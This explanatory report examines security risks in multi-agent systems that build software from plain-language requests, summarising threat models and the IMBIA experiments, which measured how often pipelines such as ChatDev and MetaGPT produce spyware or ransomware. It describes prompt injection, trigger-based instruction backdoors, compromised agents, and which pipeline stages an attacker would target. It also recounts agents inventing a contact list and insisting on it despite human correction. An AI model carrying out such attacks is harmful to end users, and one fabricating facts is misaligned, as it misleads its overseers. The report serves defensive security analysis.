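# Security risks of multi-agent systems that build software from plain-language requests

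## How a plain-language request becomes an application

A multi-agent software development system turns a plain-language description of a program into a working program by dividing the job among several AI agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a role, instructions and often tools, such as web search or code execution. It works through a task in several steps instead of answering once. One agent may draw up the requirements, another may write the code and another may test it, an arrangement called a multi-agent pipeline. Research groups published the best-known designs in 2023. Commercial app builders, such as Lovable and Replit, now offer something similar to the public. The customer types a description and gets a web application, which the service often puts online as well.

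The same features that make these systems convenient also raise security questions. Someone who asks for a calculator and receives one cannot easily tell what else the program does. Each time one agent hands work to another, stray or hostile text can change the resulting program.

### One request, from sentence to software

*Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on multi-agent pipelines, uses the example request "build a BMI calculator". Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, so the arithmetic fits on one line. The request leaves everything else open, including whether the program runs in a window or a browser, whether it accepts pounds and inches, and whether and where it keeps a history of results.

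Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, described a pipeline modeled on a software company. Its agents exchange documents, which makes a request easy to trace. A Product Manager agent, which can search the web, turns a one-sentence request into a product requirements document with goals, short "user stories" (as a user, I want to see my result at once), a survey of competing products and a list of requirements. An Architect agent reads that document and designs the system, specifying the files, data structures, libraries and how the parts call one another. A Project Manager agent breaks the design into tasks, one per code file. An Engineer agent writes the code, then writes small tests, runs them and repairs the code until the tests pass or it has used up three retries. Finally, a QA (quality assurance) Engineer agent writes further tests and looks for bugs. On a handful of sample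 tasks, mostly small games, a run took about nine minutes and produced roughly 250 lines of code across five files.

Agents post their documents to a shared message pool rather than passing them strictly from one agent to the next. Each agent picks out the documents that concern its role and starts work once everything it depends on has arrived. The user can follow the process on the screen and in the logs, but most of the output is technical, and the requirements document is probably the only item a layperson could check. Hong and colleagues also note, as a limitation, that users have difficulty interrupting an agent midway or restarting from a chosen point.

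No step in this sequence sends the open points back to the user. MetaGPT's design document has a field for anything unclear, and in the worked example that Hong and colleagues print, the Architect's entry is "The requirement is clear to me." That example opens with a request for a drawing program, but the requirements document and design that follow describe a colour meter. The appendix probably combines two runs, in which case it shows the format of each hand-over but little about what happens to any single request.

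### ChatDev and AgentVerse

In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a similar imaginary company, whose agents converse instead of filing documents. The work has three fixed phases (design, coding and testing), which are split into five subtasks. Each subtask is a dialogue between two agents, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. For the BMI calculator, a chief executive and a chief technology officer would first decide what kind of program to build. A programmer would then write the code and fill in the unfinished parts, a reviewer would read it without running it, and a tester would run it and pass back the error messages. A dialogue ends after ten rounds, or sooner if two successive revisions leave the code unchanged.

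Each phase passes on only its agreed result, without the conversation that produced it. This keeps later agents from having to process too much text, but it also means the programmer never sees a doubt raised during design if the agreed result omits it. An agent that finds an instruction vague may ask for details, but the question goes to its partner in the dialogue and the user never sees it.

Descriptions of ChatDev's roles and phases vary. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on ChatDev, describes seven roles, including a chief product officer and a designer. According to *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024), the 2023 system had a fourth phase for documentation and gave the user the source code, a list of the other software the code needs, and a manual.

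In *AgentVerse*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed team with one chosen for each request. A recruiter agent reads the request and writes job descriptions for the experts needed, though the researchers set their number in advance. For software, one expert, the solver, proposes a program and the others criticise it, repeating this until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. An evaluator then compares the result with the request. If the result falls short, the evaluator's comments go back to the recruiter, which may change the team. Chen and colleagues tested this on a desktop calculator in Python, a task similar to the BMI calculator. The group's program was more user-friendly than a single agent's, with colours, keyboard input and better error handling.

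The three frameworks also differ in which agents read the user's own words. Wang and colleagues report that MetaGPT sends the request only to its first agent, while ChatDev and AgentVerse send it to all of them, and they suggest this is the likely reason MetaGPT held up better against malicious users. AgentVerse's published coding prompts do give the task description to the recruiter, solver, reviewers and evaluator. But MetaGPT does not fully isolate its other agents from the request. In the worked example, the requirements document opens with a section headed "Original Requirements", which restates the request for every agent that reads the document. Wang and colleagues also compare the order of work. ChatDev and MetaGPT follow the waterfall model, in which each phase finishes before the next begins. AgentVerse is closer to agile development, in which a team revisits its work in short cycles,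 and they argue that this gives a single compromised agent less chance of controlling a whole phase.

The original evaluations tested whether the software worked but did not measure its security. Qian and colleagues scored programs on whether they contained unfinished placeholders, whether they ran, and how closely the code matched the request. A BMI calculator that computed the right figure but also sent it to a stranger could score well on all three. The papers disagree even about how well the software runs. Hong and colleagues give MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 for running correctly and ChatDev 2.25, while Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's. The tasks and measures differ, and each group found that its own system performed better. Qian and colleagues acknowledged that the technology suited prototypes better than complex real-world applications.

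### What people use in 2026

These designs date from 2023 and 2024, and their first experiments ran mostly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. ChatDev has since changed its purpose. According to its README, version 2.0 dates from 7 January 2026, and the old virtual company is maintained on a separate branch. OpenBMB, the group that maintains the code, describes the new version in *ChatDev 2.0 Release* as a general platform for orchestrating agents on any kind of task. Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 academic and industry studies in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*. They still name MetaGPT and ChatDev as examples of the field and call practical adoption early-stage, but their search ended in September 2025.

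The systems with large user numbers are commercial products. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, quote Lovable's own figures from early 2026 of more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day. Replit claims a community of more than 40 million. Besides these app builders, there are coding agents such as Claude Code, a command-line tool from the AI company Anthropic that works directly on a folder of code.

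The model in each of these products runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The harness determines whether one agent does the work or several. A coding agent may start subagents, each of which takes one piece of the job. Deng and colleagues used Claude Code and GitHub Copilot in this way to search applications for flaws. A main agent inspected the code, identified the technologies in it and called a specialist subagent for each. Both products can therefore run as multi-agent systems, but Deng and colleagues do not report how many agents wrote the applications they audited. They recognised those applications by traces such as a configuration folder or a signature in the change history, which show which product was used but not how many agents it ran.

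How Lovable and Replit divide the work internally is even less clear. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, describe it. This limits which findings from the research pipelines apply to these services. A finding about flaws in finished code applies to an app builder's output however many agents wrote it, but a finding that the tester is the agent most worth protecting applies only if the service has a tester that sees the same material as the one studied.

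### Flaws and sabotage

The calculator that AgentVerse's group of agents wrote contains a vulnerability, an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. It calculates results by passing the display's contents to Python's eval function, which runs any expression it receives, not just arithmetic. Unlike the group's version, the single agent's version blocked eval from using Python's built-in functions, but the evaluator still flagged it as a security risk. The flaw hardly matters on a desktop calculator, because only the owner types into it. If the same code ran behind a public web page, a visitor might be able to run commands on the server.

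Malicious code is code written to harm the person who runs the software, or others. A malicious BMI calculator could give correct results but also send every height and weight to an outsider. Wang and colleagues list twelve such behaviours, from intercepting what the user types to encrypting files and demanding that the user contact the attacker.

Malicious code differs from a vulnerability in its purpose, which is hard to determine from the code alone. Vulnerabilities are catalogued publicly in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and tools can search for many of the listed types by static analysis, which means checking code without running it. Malicious code is harder to identify this way because it may perform ordinary operations. Web applications routinely send data to servers, for example, and whether this is theft depends on who receives the data and whether the user agreed. An attacker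 may also plant a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake and exploit it later. This is malicious code by purpose, but a scanner would report it as a vulnerability, if it detected it at all. Studies of the two problems therefore measure different things, and a low rate of one cannot be used to infer the rate of the other.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two sources of malicious code. In the malicious-user case (MU-BA, for "malicious user, benign agents"), the person asks uncompromised agents for harmful software. In the malicious-agent case (BU-MA, for "benign user, malicious agents"), the request is harmless, but someone has tampered with one or more of the agents. Researchers usually report the results of such experiments as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate's meaning depends on that goal, because getting an agent to write a harmful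 line is easier than getting a finished program to carry it out.

An attacker who controls neither the user nor the agents can still use prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wrongly follow it as an instruction. MetaGPT's Product Manager can search the web, so an attacker could plant an instruction for it in a page about body mass index. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it. For the BMI calculator, these include the request, the agents' instructions, the pages they read, the messages in the pool, the libraries the code uses and the machine that runs the tests.

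### When nobody reads the code

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a style of programming in which one can "forget that the code even exists". Thorgeirsson and colleagues note that some writers now apply the term to any programming with AI, while others reserve it for building software without reviewing the code. They add that Google Cloud's documentation recognises both a pure version and one in which the user understands and refines the code. The narrower sense, in which AI creates the software from plain-language requests and people read little or none of the code, is more useful for discussing security. Researchers cannot easily observe whether people read the code, so they measure how much of it AI wrote. Deng and colleagues counted an application as vibe-coded if AI had made the first entry in its change history and at least 90%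 of both the later changes and the lines. An application that meets these criteria might still have an owner who read the code.

Users who don't see the code judge the program by what it does. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had 100 students build small web applications by describing what they wanted, trying the result and asking for changes, without seeing the code. Knowledge of computer science predicted how well the students did (a correlation of .39), as did writing skill (.29). Technical knowledge seems to help even when the code is hidden, and many customers of app builders lack it. Replit's chief executive has claimed that 75% of its users never write any code.

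In a pipeline, a reviewer agent checks another agent's code before the system accepts it. ChatDev's reviewers could catch real problems, and could catch more when their instructions told them to look carefully for bugs. But about 35% of their exchanges with the programmer were about code the programmer had not yet written, more than any other subject. A reviewer that spends its rounds on missing functions may give little attention to a working function that does something the user would object to.

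The larger change is that the system now makes decisions that developers used to make before writing code. In what Deng and colleagues call AI-assisted programming, a developer accepts suggestions from a model but remains responsible for the design and the review. In vibe coding, the system also decides how the parts fit together, where the data is stored and where the trust boundaries are, which are the points where the program must stop trusting its input. If the BMI calculator goes online with a history of past results, it needs accounts, a database and a rule about who may read which entry. The owner might test it by logging in, entering some numbers and checking that her own history appears, but that test would succeed even if every visitor could read every other visitor's weight.

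Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the 200 live applications they audited. They also cite a public record of much the same failure, CVE-2025-48757, which is listed in the international register of known vulnerabilities with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It concerns databases behind sites that Lovable generated. The databases had inadequate row-level security, the rules that restrict each visitor to the entries meant for them, so people could read other users' data without logging in.

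## Threat models of the build process

A threat model describes who might attack a system, where they could get in and what harm would follow. Security teams usually draw one up before an attack, to decide what to protect. It can show that an attack is possible, but not how often attackers try it or succeed. Those figures have to come from experiments, audits and incident reports.

### Four outcomes

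The build of a BMI calculator can go wrong in four ways, and each calls for a different defence.

- A user obtains malicious software on purpose. He asks for a calculator that secretly copies what people type, then passes it on to others. They are the victims, and the service that builds the program is the only party in a position to refuse.
- A user receives malicious software unknowingly. She asked for an ordinary calculator, and somebody else arranged for the extra code.
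- A user receives vulnerable software although nobody attacked the build. The calculator lacks a rule about who may read the stored weights, and an attacker comes in, if at all, only once it is online.
- The build harms the machine or account it runs on. Code that an agent runs as a test deletes files or steals passwords, even if the finished calculator is clean.

One cause can produce several of these outcomes. A malicious package, for example, may run during testing and also end up in the finished program. Harm to the machine or account doesn't require an attacker, since an agent can delete the wrong database by mistake. A defence against one outcome may not prevent another. For example, a service that refuses every request for spyware can still produce a calculator that leaks its users' data.

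### The malicious user and the malicious agent

Wang and colleagues define their two cases by where the malicious instructions enter. Let *b* be the harmless requirements, *m* the malicious instructions and *A* the set of agents. In the malicious-user case (MU-BA), the user adds *m* to the request, and the resulting software is *A*(*b* + *m*). In the malicious-agent case (BU-MA), the user sends only *b*, but an attacker has added *m* to the standing instructions of one or more agents. This turns *A* into a compromised set *A′*, and the resulting software is *A′*(*b*). In both cases *m* has the same three parts: a summary of the covert task, a fuller description of it, and instructions and code snippets for carrying it out.

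A malicious user needs only a customer's account, while an attacker who wants to create a malicious agent must be able to change an agent's instructions. Wang and colleagues worry that malicious users with little expertise could therefore build harmful software, although a user who can supply the code snippets already has some expertise.

Neither definition covers attacks such as prompt injection through a web page, package tampering, or altering code as it passes between agents. Both also exclude flaws that arise without an attacker.

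### Where an attacker can get in

The table shows the attack surface of a pipeline that builds software and puts it online. The last column compares the pipeline with a single model that answers one prompt with text and has no tools. A chatbot that can search the web or run code shares more of the pipeline's entry points than this model does.

| Entry point | Who could interfere | What could follow | Does a single model answering one prompt have it? |
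|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user, or the author of a text that the user pastes in | Malicious software, wanted or unwanted | Yes |
| Agent instructions and suppliers | An insider, an intruder, or a supplier of agents or ready-made instructions | Hidden malicious code in every build, or only in builds whose request contains a trigger | Partly: it has one set of instructions and one supplier |
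| Messages between agents | An intruder on the channel or a compromised agent; errors need no attacker | Altered requirements or code, false approvals | No |
| Shared memory and code | Anyone who can write to the store, including other agents | False or hostile content that shapes later steps and later builds | Only if the user pastes in existing code |
| Tools and packages | Publishers of packages, tools and web pages, or whoever takes over their accounts | Hostile instructions to agents, malicious code in the application or on the build machine | Packages yes, if the user installs what the model suggests; tools no |
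| The machine that runs the build | Anyone whose code or commands reach it | Stolen passwords, deleted files, access to connected systems | No: the user decides whether to run the code |
| Deployment settings | An intruder in the owner's account, or an agent that changes the settings; an unsafe default needs no attacker | Private data open to strangers | No: the user sets up the hosting, perhaps on the model's advice |

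The pipeline also gives the user fewer chances to notice a problem. Someone who gets code from a single model has to copy it, run it and find somewhere to host it, and might notice something odd at any of these steps. In a pipeline, the agents carry out these steps themselves.

*Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats, examines four agent systems, including ChatDev. It sorts threats by source into hostile input, flaws in the model itself, and attacks that combine the two. Hostile input is more dangerous in ChatDev than in a single model because agents can copy it to one another and ChatDev runs the code it writes. A malicious instruction that survives until the testing phase could therefore execute on the user's computer.

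The model flaw that Gan and colleagues discuss most is hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. In ChatDev, an agent that asks its partner for details gets a more exact specification, but repeated exchanges can also amplify a small error, and language models tend to stick to their early mistakes. In the combined threat, an "instruction backdoor", a malicious insider on the development team writes a hidden rule into one agent's instructions, and the agent follows it only when a certain trigger appears in the user's request. Tests without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor. Gan and colleagues inferred these plausible weaknesses from studies of other systems and did not attack ChatDev itself.

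Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, focused on the hand-over of code. Their pipeline has a coder, a reviewer and a tester, and their threat model contains two threats. They match each threat to three existing frameworks: Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types such as spoofing and tampering; ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI from the research organisation MITRE; and ATFAA, a framework for autonomous agents that they attribute to Amazon Web Services.

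| Threat | STRIDE | ATLAS | ATFAA | Meaning in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Spoofing | Phishing, impersonation, unsecured credentials | Trust boundary | Someone with access to the code adds or changes malicious code |
| AI reasoning manipulation | Tampering | Manipulation of output components that users trust | Cognitive architecture | The agents approve code they should reject |

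Classifying code injection as spoofing is odd, since changing someone else's code is a textbook case of tampering. The ATLAS entries suggest that Bowers and colleagues classified this threat by how the attacker gets in, by posing as somebody with access, and the other threat by its effect. The mapping helps a security team find known defences against phishing or stolen credentials, but it does not rank the threats or estimate their likelihood.

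Bowers and colleagues also assume a powerful attacker who has full access to the coder's output through social engineering, an insider, a software vulnerability or intercepted messages. The attacker changes the code once in the milder version and after every response from the coder in the stronger one. Because this threat model assumes the attacker has already broken in, experiments built on it measure whether the remaining agents detect the tampering, not how hard it is to break in.

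*Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, by Gumbley and Ryan, covers tools, packages and the build machine. It discusses coding assistants such as Cursor, which may use only one agent but have the same entry points as multi-agent systems. These include the rules file, a text file of instructions that the assistant reads before it starts work, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. When Gumbley and Ryan wrote, MCP did not by default check who was at the other end of a connection or whether a tool had changed. A hostile rules file, tool or package can give the assistant instructions, and the assistant can then run commands, install more packages or change configuration files. Because software developers usually have broad permissions, an attacker who controls the assistant may get from one laptop to a company's live systems.

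Deployment settings have received the least attention. ChatDev delivers code but does not host it, and the threat model of Bowers and colleagues covers only coding, review and unit testing. Gumbley and Ryan come closest to addressing deployment settings when they warn about changed configuration files. Yet the exposed databases behind Lovable sites resulted from faulty deployment settings, with no attacker involved in the build.

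### Errors that spread without an attacker

A wrong statement can travel through a pipeline by the same routes as a hostile one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes how this happens. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government. It covers agents in organisations generally, but much of it applies directly to software pipelines.

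Reid and colleagues use the term "cascading reliability failure" for cases where one agent makes a mistake, the next accepts it as valid input and builds on it, and the consequences often grow with each step. This is more likely when agents pass each other free text, in which a wrong statement looks much like a right one; when they share a base model and therefore its blind spots; and when no agent compares the final result with what the user asked for. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

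For the BMI calculator, this points to the requirements document. If it does not state that results are private, nothing prompts the architect to design accounts or the tester to check that one visitor cannot read another's history. Deliberate sabotage may follow a different pattern, since Wang and colleagues found tampering with the coding or testing agents more effective than tampering with the design agents.

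A second agent's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and others. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coder could share even more of the coder's errors. Models also tend to go along with an apparent majority, so agents that discuss a problem may end up agreeing on an error.

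Agents can accept an invented fact because a shared file appears to confirm it. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work side by side. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents were organising an event rather than writing software, but a code repository is also a shared store whose contents agents tend to trust. Having models from different companies was not enough on its own to stop the error.

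Reid and colleagues' main proposed remedy is a structured hand-over, a form with fixed fields in place of free text. In their example, a booking agent finds the departure airport blank and asks for it instead of guessing. This works only if the sender leaves the field blank when it doesn't have the answer, instead of filling it with an assurance like the one MetaGPT's Architect gave.

An attacker can also exploit some of these weaknesses. In a "confused deputy" failure, an agent that lacks permission for an action asks an agent with permission to perform it, and the second agent complies because it assumes that someone approved the request. For example, a research agent that cannot run commands might read one on a hostile web page and pass it to the tester to run. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, rather than only once at the start of the task.

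### OWASP's list for agentic applications

The broadest of these threat lists comes from OWASP, an open community of security specialists best known for its lists of the main risks to web applications. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and the reviewers included representatives of the US standards institute NIST and the European Commission.

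Seven of the ten entries correspond to parts of the attack surface. "Agent goal hijack" occurs when hidden instructions, in the request or in anything else the agent reads, redirect the agent. "Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities" covers suppliers, tools and packages, "insecure inter-agent communication" covers messages, and "memory and context poisoning" covers shared memory. "Unexpected code execution" and "identity and privilege abuse" concern the build machine and the accounts it can reach, and "tool misuse" covers agents' harmful use of legitimate tools. The other three entries describe how harm develops: "cascading failures", "human-agent trust exploitation" (people approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation sounds convincing) and "rogue agents".

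OWASP wrote the list for organisations that run agents, so it has no entry for users who deliberately request malicious software and no separate entry for ordinary flaws in finished code. However, the "unexpected code execution" entry includes agents that generate unsafe code without proper review, according to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks "are not theoretical", and their announcement names an example for six of them, but not for identity abuse, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures or trust exploitation. Insecure communication and cascading failures are the risks most specific to systems with several agents, and at the time of publication the case for them rested more on reasoning than on named incidents. A later OWASP report ties nearly every category of risk to registered vulnerabilities,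 vendor warnings or breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. These cases don't show how often such problems occur, because nobody has counted the builds in which nothing went wrong.

### How realistic is a malicious agent?

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways a pipeline might come to contain a malicious agent. Companies with different specialities might each develop an expert agent, and a larger system might combine them without central control. Alternatively, an attacker might compromise an agent in a system spread over many machines. They present the first as a possible development and give no example of a software pipeline assembled this way. But ChatDev and MetaGPT, two of the three frameworks they attacked, each ship as a single codebase in which the agents are mostly role descriptions, so nobody outside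 the project supplies the tester agent.

Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems that mix agents from several organisations. They expect mixed systems to become more common. In a single-organisation system, a malicious agent requires an insider or a break-in.

A break-in is the better-founded assumption, partly because an attacker doesn't have to break into the agent itself. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the software that connects it to its model, and outsiders often write some of these. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to their models, was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The incident shows that a supplier's software can give an attacker access to many agent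 systems at once, though not that anyone has used such access to plant code in the programs agents write.

An attacker who can rewrite a tester's instructions can perhaps also change the finished program directly, and might prefer to because it is simpler and more reliable. However, altered instructions affect every later build, and they are in plain English, which most code scanners are not designed to judge.

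It is harder to tell which threat models apply to commercial app builders, because their internal design is often unpublished. If one company controls all the agents in its product, the threat of agents from outside suppliers mostly does not apply, but an insider attack or a break-in is still possible. A customer who connects a third-party tool to the builder also introduces an outside supplier.

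## Attacks that make a whole pipeline produce malicious software

Wang and colleagues, who defined the malicious-user and malicious-agent cases, tested both on ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse. They call their attack the Implicit Malicious Behavior Injection Attack (IMBIA) and their defence Adv-IMBIA. They published the results in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. A malicious user got working malicious software from ChatDev in 93% of attempts, and compromised agents added it to MetaGPT's output in 84%. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so these figures may not hold for current tools.

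### How the experiment worked

In the notation used earlier, the malicious text *m* reaches the agents *A* either through the request, which gives *A*(*b* + *m*), or through their instructions, which gives *A′*(*b*). To find out which agents matter most, Wang and colleagues divided *A* into design agents *D*, coding agents *C* and testing agents *T*. An attacker who compromises only the design agents adds *m* to each one's standing instructions, and the resulting software is (*D′* ∪ *C* ∪ *T*)(*b*).

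The harmless requests came from a collection of 1,200 software descriptions that ChatDev's developers had compiled. The collection has 40 categories, and Wang and colleagues drew one request at random from each. They combined every request with each of 12 malicious behaviours, which makes 480 test cases. The behaviours belong to five families:

- Trojans, which pose as useful programs (three behaviours: sending out what the user types, sending out personal data, and contacting outside addresses that may hold malicious files)
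- spyware (three: copying the clipboard, the keystrokes or the screen)
- adware (three: showing adverts, opening advertising pages, and putting adverts on the clipboard)
- ransomware (two: encrypting files, and locking the screen)
- a virus (one: copying malicious code into other files)

The test cases differ a lot in the harm they do. A quarter are adware, and one of the adware behaviours only puts an unwanted advert in the program's window. A system could therefore have a high average success rate even if it refused the worst requests. ChatDev's 93% mostly rules this out. It had about 446 successes and 34 failures, so even if all 34 failures had been ransomware, 46 of the 80 ransomware programs would have worked. MetaGPT's rate of 45% is low enough that all 80 could have failed.

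GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, read the code of each program and rated it on a four-level scale: no malicious code, malicious code that would not work, malicious code that works but with limits or visible signs, and malicious code that works fully and covertly. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced software able to carry out the malicious behaviour, which presumably means the top two levels. The reject rate counts both refusals and clean programs, so it includes cases in which the agents overlooked the malicious part. The two rates do not add up to 100%, probably because some programs contained malicious code that would not work.

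To check the judge, people with bachelor's degrees assessed 407 programs. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's 86.34% of the time, averaged over the 12 behaviours. Agreement was lowest, at 76%, for programs that open advertising pages and highest, at 97%, for programs that display adverts. The programs came from GPT-3.5, because GPT-4o-mini produced too few failed attacks to make a useful test. GPT-3.5's success rate was 63%, so a judge that called every program malicious would have agreed with people more often than not. All 407 programs also came from ChatDev with a malicious user, so the check did not cover the other two frameworks or compromised agents. Wang and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o tended to count too many programs as malicious or too few. Errors of this size could explain a difference of a few points between two systems, but probably not the gap between 93% and 45%.

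### Results on the three frameworks

With a malicious user, the attack succeeded in 93% of attempts on ChatDev, 45% on MetaGPT and 71% on AgentVerse. With malicious agents, the rates were 71%, 84% and 45%, respectively. Of the three systems, MetaGPT was the most resistant to a malicious user but the most vulnerable to malicious agents.

For the malicious-agent attack, Wang and colleagues tried seven combinations of compromised agents on each framework and reported the one that worked best. An attacker who can reach only one particular agent may do much worse than the 84% reported for MetaGPT. The malicious-user attack involved no such selection, so the selection may explain some of the difference between MetaGPT's 45% under that attack and its 84% under the malicious-agent attack.

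Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture, since MetaGPT shows the user's request to only some agents and AgentVerse's agents hold group discussions. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test either separately, for instance by changing MetaGPT so that every agent reads the request. The frameworks differ in many other ways, and AgentVerse is not a dedicated software tool. Wang and colleagues had to modify its calculator task to save code files, and they rewrote the criteria it uses to decide whether to do another round.

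MetaGPT's low rate with malicious users may also arise because the Product Manager agent loses details of the covert task when it turns the request into a requirements document. If so, the low rate would not show that the system can recognise malicious requests, and a better Product Manager could make the system easier to abuse.

The attack did not noticeably lower the quality of the software, as measured by the scores ChatDev's developers had used, and the code remained about as similar to the harmless request as before. Someone who asked for a BMI calculator and tried it out might therefore not notice hidden spyware, though they would eventually see adverts or ransom demands.

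### Which agents an attacker would choose

The seven combinations were design only, coding only, testing only, the three possible pairs, and all three phases together. In ChatDev, compromising the testing phase alone worked best, and compromising design alone almost never worked. In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, coding was the most effective single phase to compromise, and coding plus testing was the most effective pair. Design was the least effective single phase in MetaGPT, while design and testing were about equally effective in AgentVerse. Wang and colleagues conclude that security checks matter most late in the process.

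The word "testing" is slightly misleading for ChatDev, because its programmer agent works in both the coding and testing phases. Wang and colleagues treated it as two separate agents for this experiment. Compromising the testing phase therefore affected the programmer that makes the last corrections to the code, as well as the agent that tries the program out. This makes the result less surprising, because the fewest checks follow the last edits. It also suggests that other systems should protect any agent that can still change the code after the final review, whatever its title.

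Compromising every agent was not the strongest attack on any of the three frameworks. In ChatDev, compromising both the coding and testing agents had a lower success rate than compromising the testing agents alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that testing agents retain the output of earlier phases, so malicious code from the coding phase can trigger the model's safety training. More generally, they think that the covert task conflicts with the user's task, and that compromising more agents increases this conflict. They connect this to an observation in PsySafe, an earlier framework for testing multi-agent safety, that agents tend to reflect critically on their actions in later stages.

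Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that every agent that receives the malicious text might refuse it, so an attacker has a better chance of avoiding refusals by involving as few agents as possible. Telling the explanations apart would require a record of where in the pipeline each failed attack stopped. Under either explanation, an attacker does not need to control the whole pipeline.

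Other attacks may not affect the phases in the same order. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the reverse order in ChatDev, with design the most exposed phase and testing the least. However, they were trying to get answers to openly harmful requests rather than to hide a function in ordinary software.

### How much help the attacker supplied

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the malicious text to see what each contributed. With only the short summary of the covert task, the success rate fell by 33 points in the malicious-user case and 17 points in the malicious-agent case, but stayed above 54% in both. These figures are consistent with ChatDev, where the rates would be about 60% and 54%. The fuller description of the task raised the success rate more than the code instructions did.

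The summary-only success rate of roughly 60% is a better guide to what people with little expertise could do than the 93% rate for the full text, which also contains code snippets and descriptions that help prevent ordinary programming mistakes. But researchers wrote the summaries, which specify fairly exactly what the program should do and when. The 60% rate therefore probably overestimates how often someone with only a vague idea of what to ask for would succeed.

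*Breaking the Code* (2025) offers more direct evidence, though it tested single coding agents rather than pipelines. Each agent received one malicious request, and the attacker needed no knowledge of programming or security. The agents produced malicious code that ran without errors in about 42% of attempts with DeepSeek-R1, 41% with Mistral Large and 34% with Qwen3-235B. People without technical skills could therefore get working malicious code from some 2025 models without a multi-agent pipeline.

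### Are more advanced models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues ran the malicious-user attack on ChatDev with 13 models and concluded that more advanced models were usually more vulnerable. The table groups their results by model family. The last column is 100% minus the success and reject rates.

| Model | Attack success rate | Reject rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.9% | 4.8% | 32.3% |
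| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 5.2% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| o3 | 81.1% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.8% | 5.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 9.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.2% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
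| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 10.6% | 14.6% |

Comparisons within a family are fairer than comparisons across the whole table, because one company's models are usually trained more similarly. The Llama models give the cleanest test because they belong to one generation and differ mainly in size. The success rate rises from 42% for the smallest to 78% for the largest. The rate is also higher for the newer Claude model than for the older one, and higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the lighter Flash, although a gap of 8 points is small enough for the judge's errors to matter.

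The other two of the five families do not fit the claim. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, has the highest rate of all 13 models, 12 points above the far more capable o3. DeepSeek-R1, which builds on DeepSeek-V3 and reasons at length before it answers, has a rate 9 points lower than V3's. One of these exceptions is the model used for most of the study.

Where the pattern holds, it mostly reflects differences in competence. Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly lower reject rate than the largest Llama, so it was no better at deliberately keeping malicious software from users. But nearly half of its attempts fell in the remainder, presumably because the malicious code did not work. The largest model's success rate was 36 percentage points higher, and its remainder was 38 points smaller. GPT-3.5 likewise had a reject rate of under 5%, and its success rate was low mostly because of its remainder. Among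 the Claude models, the newer one even rejected slightly more attempts than the older one.

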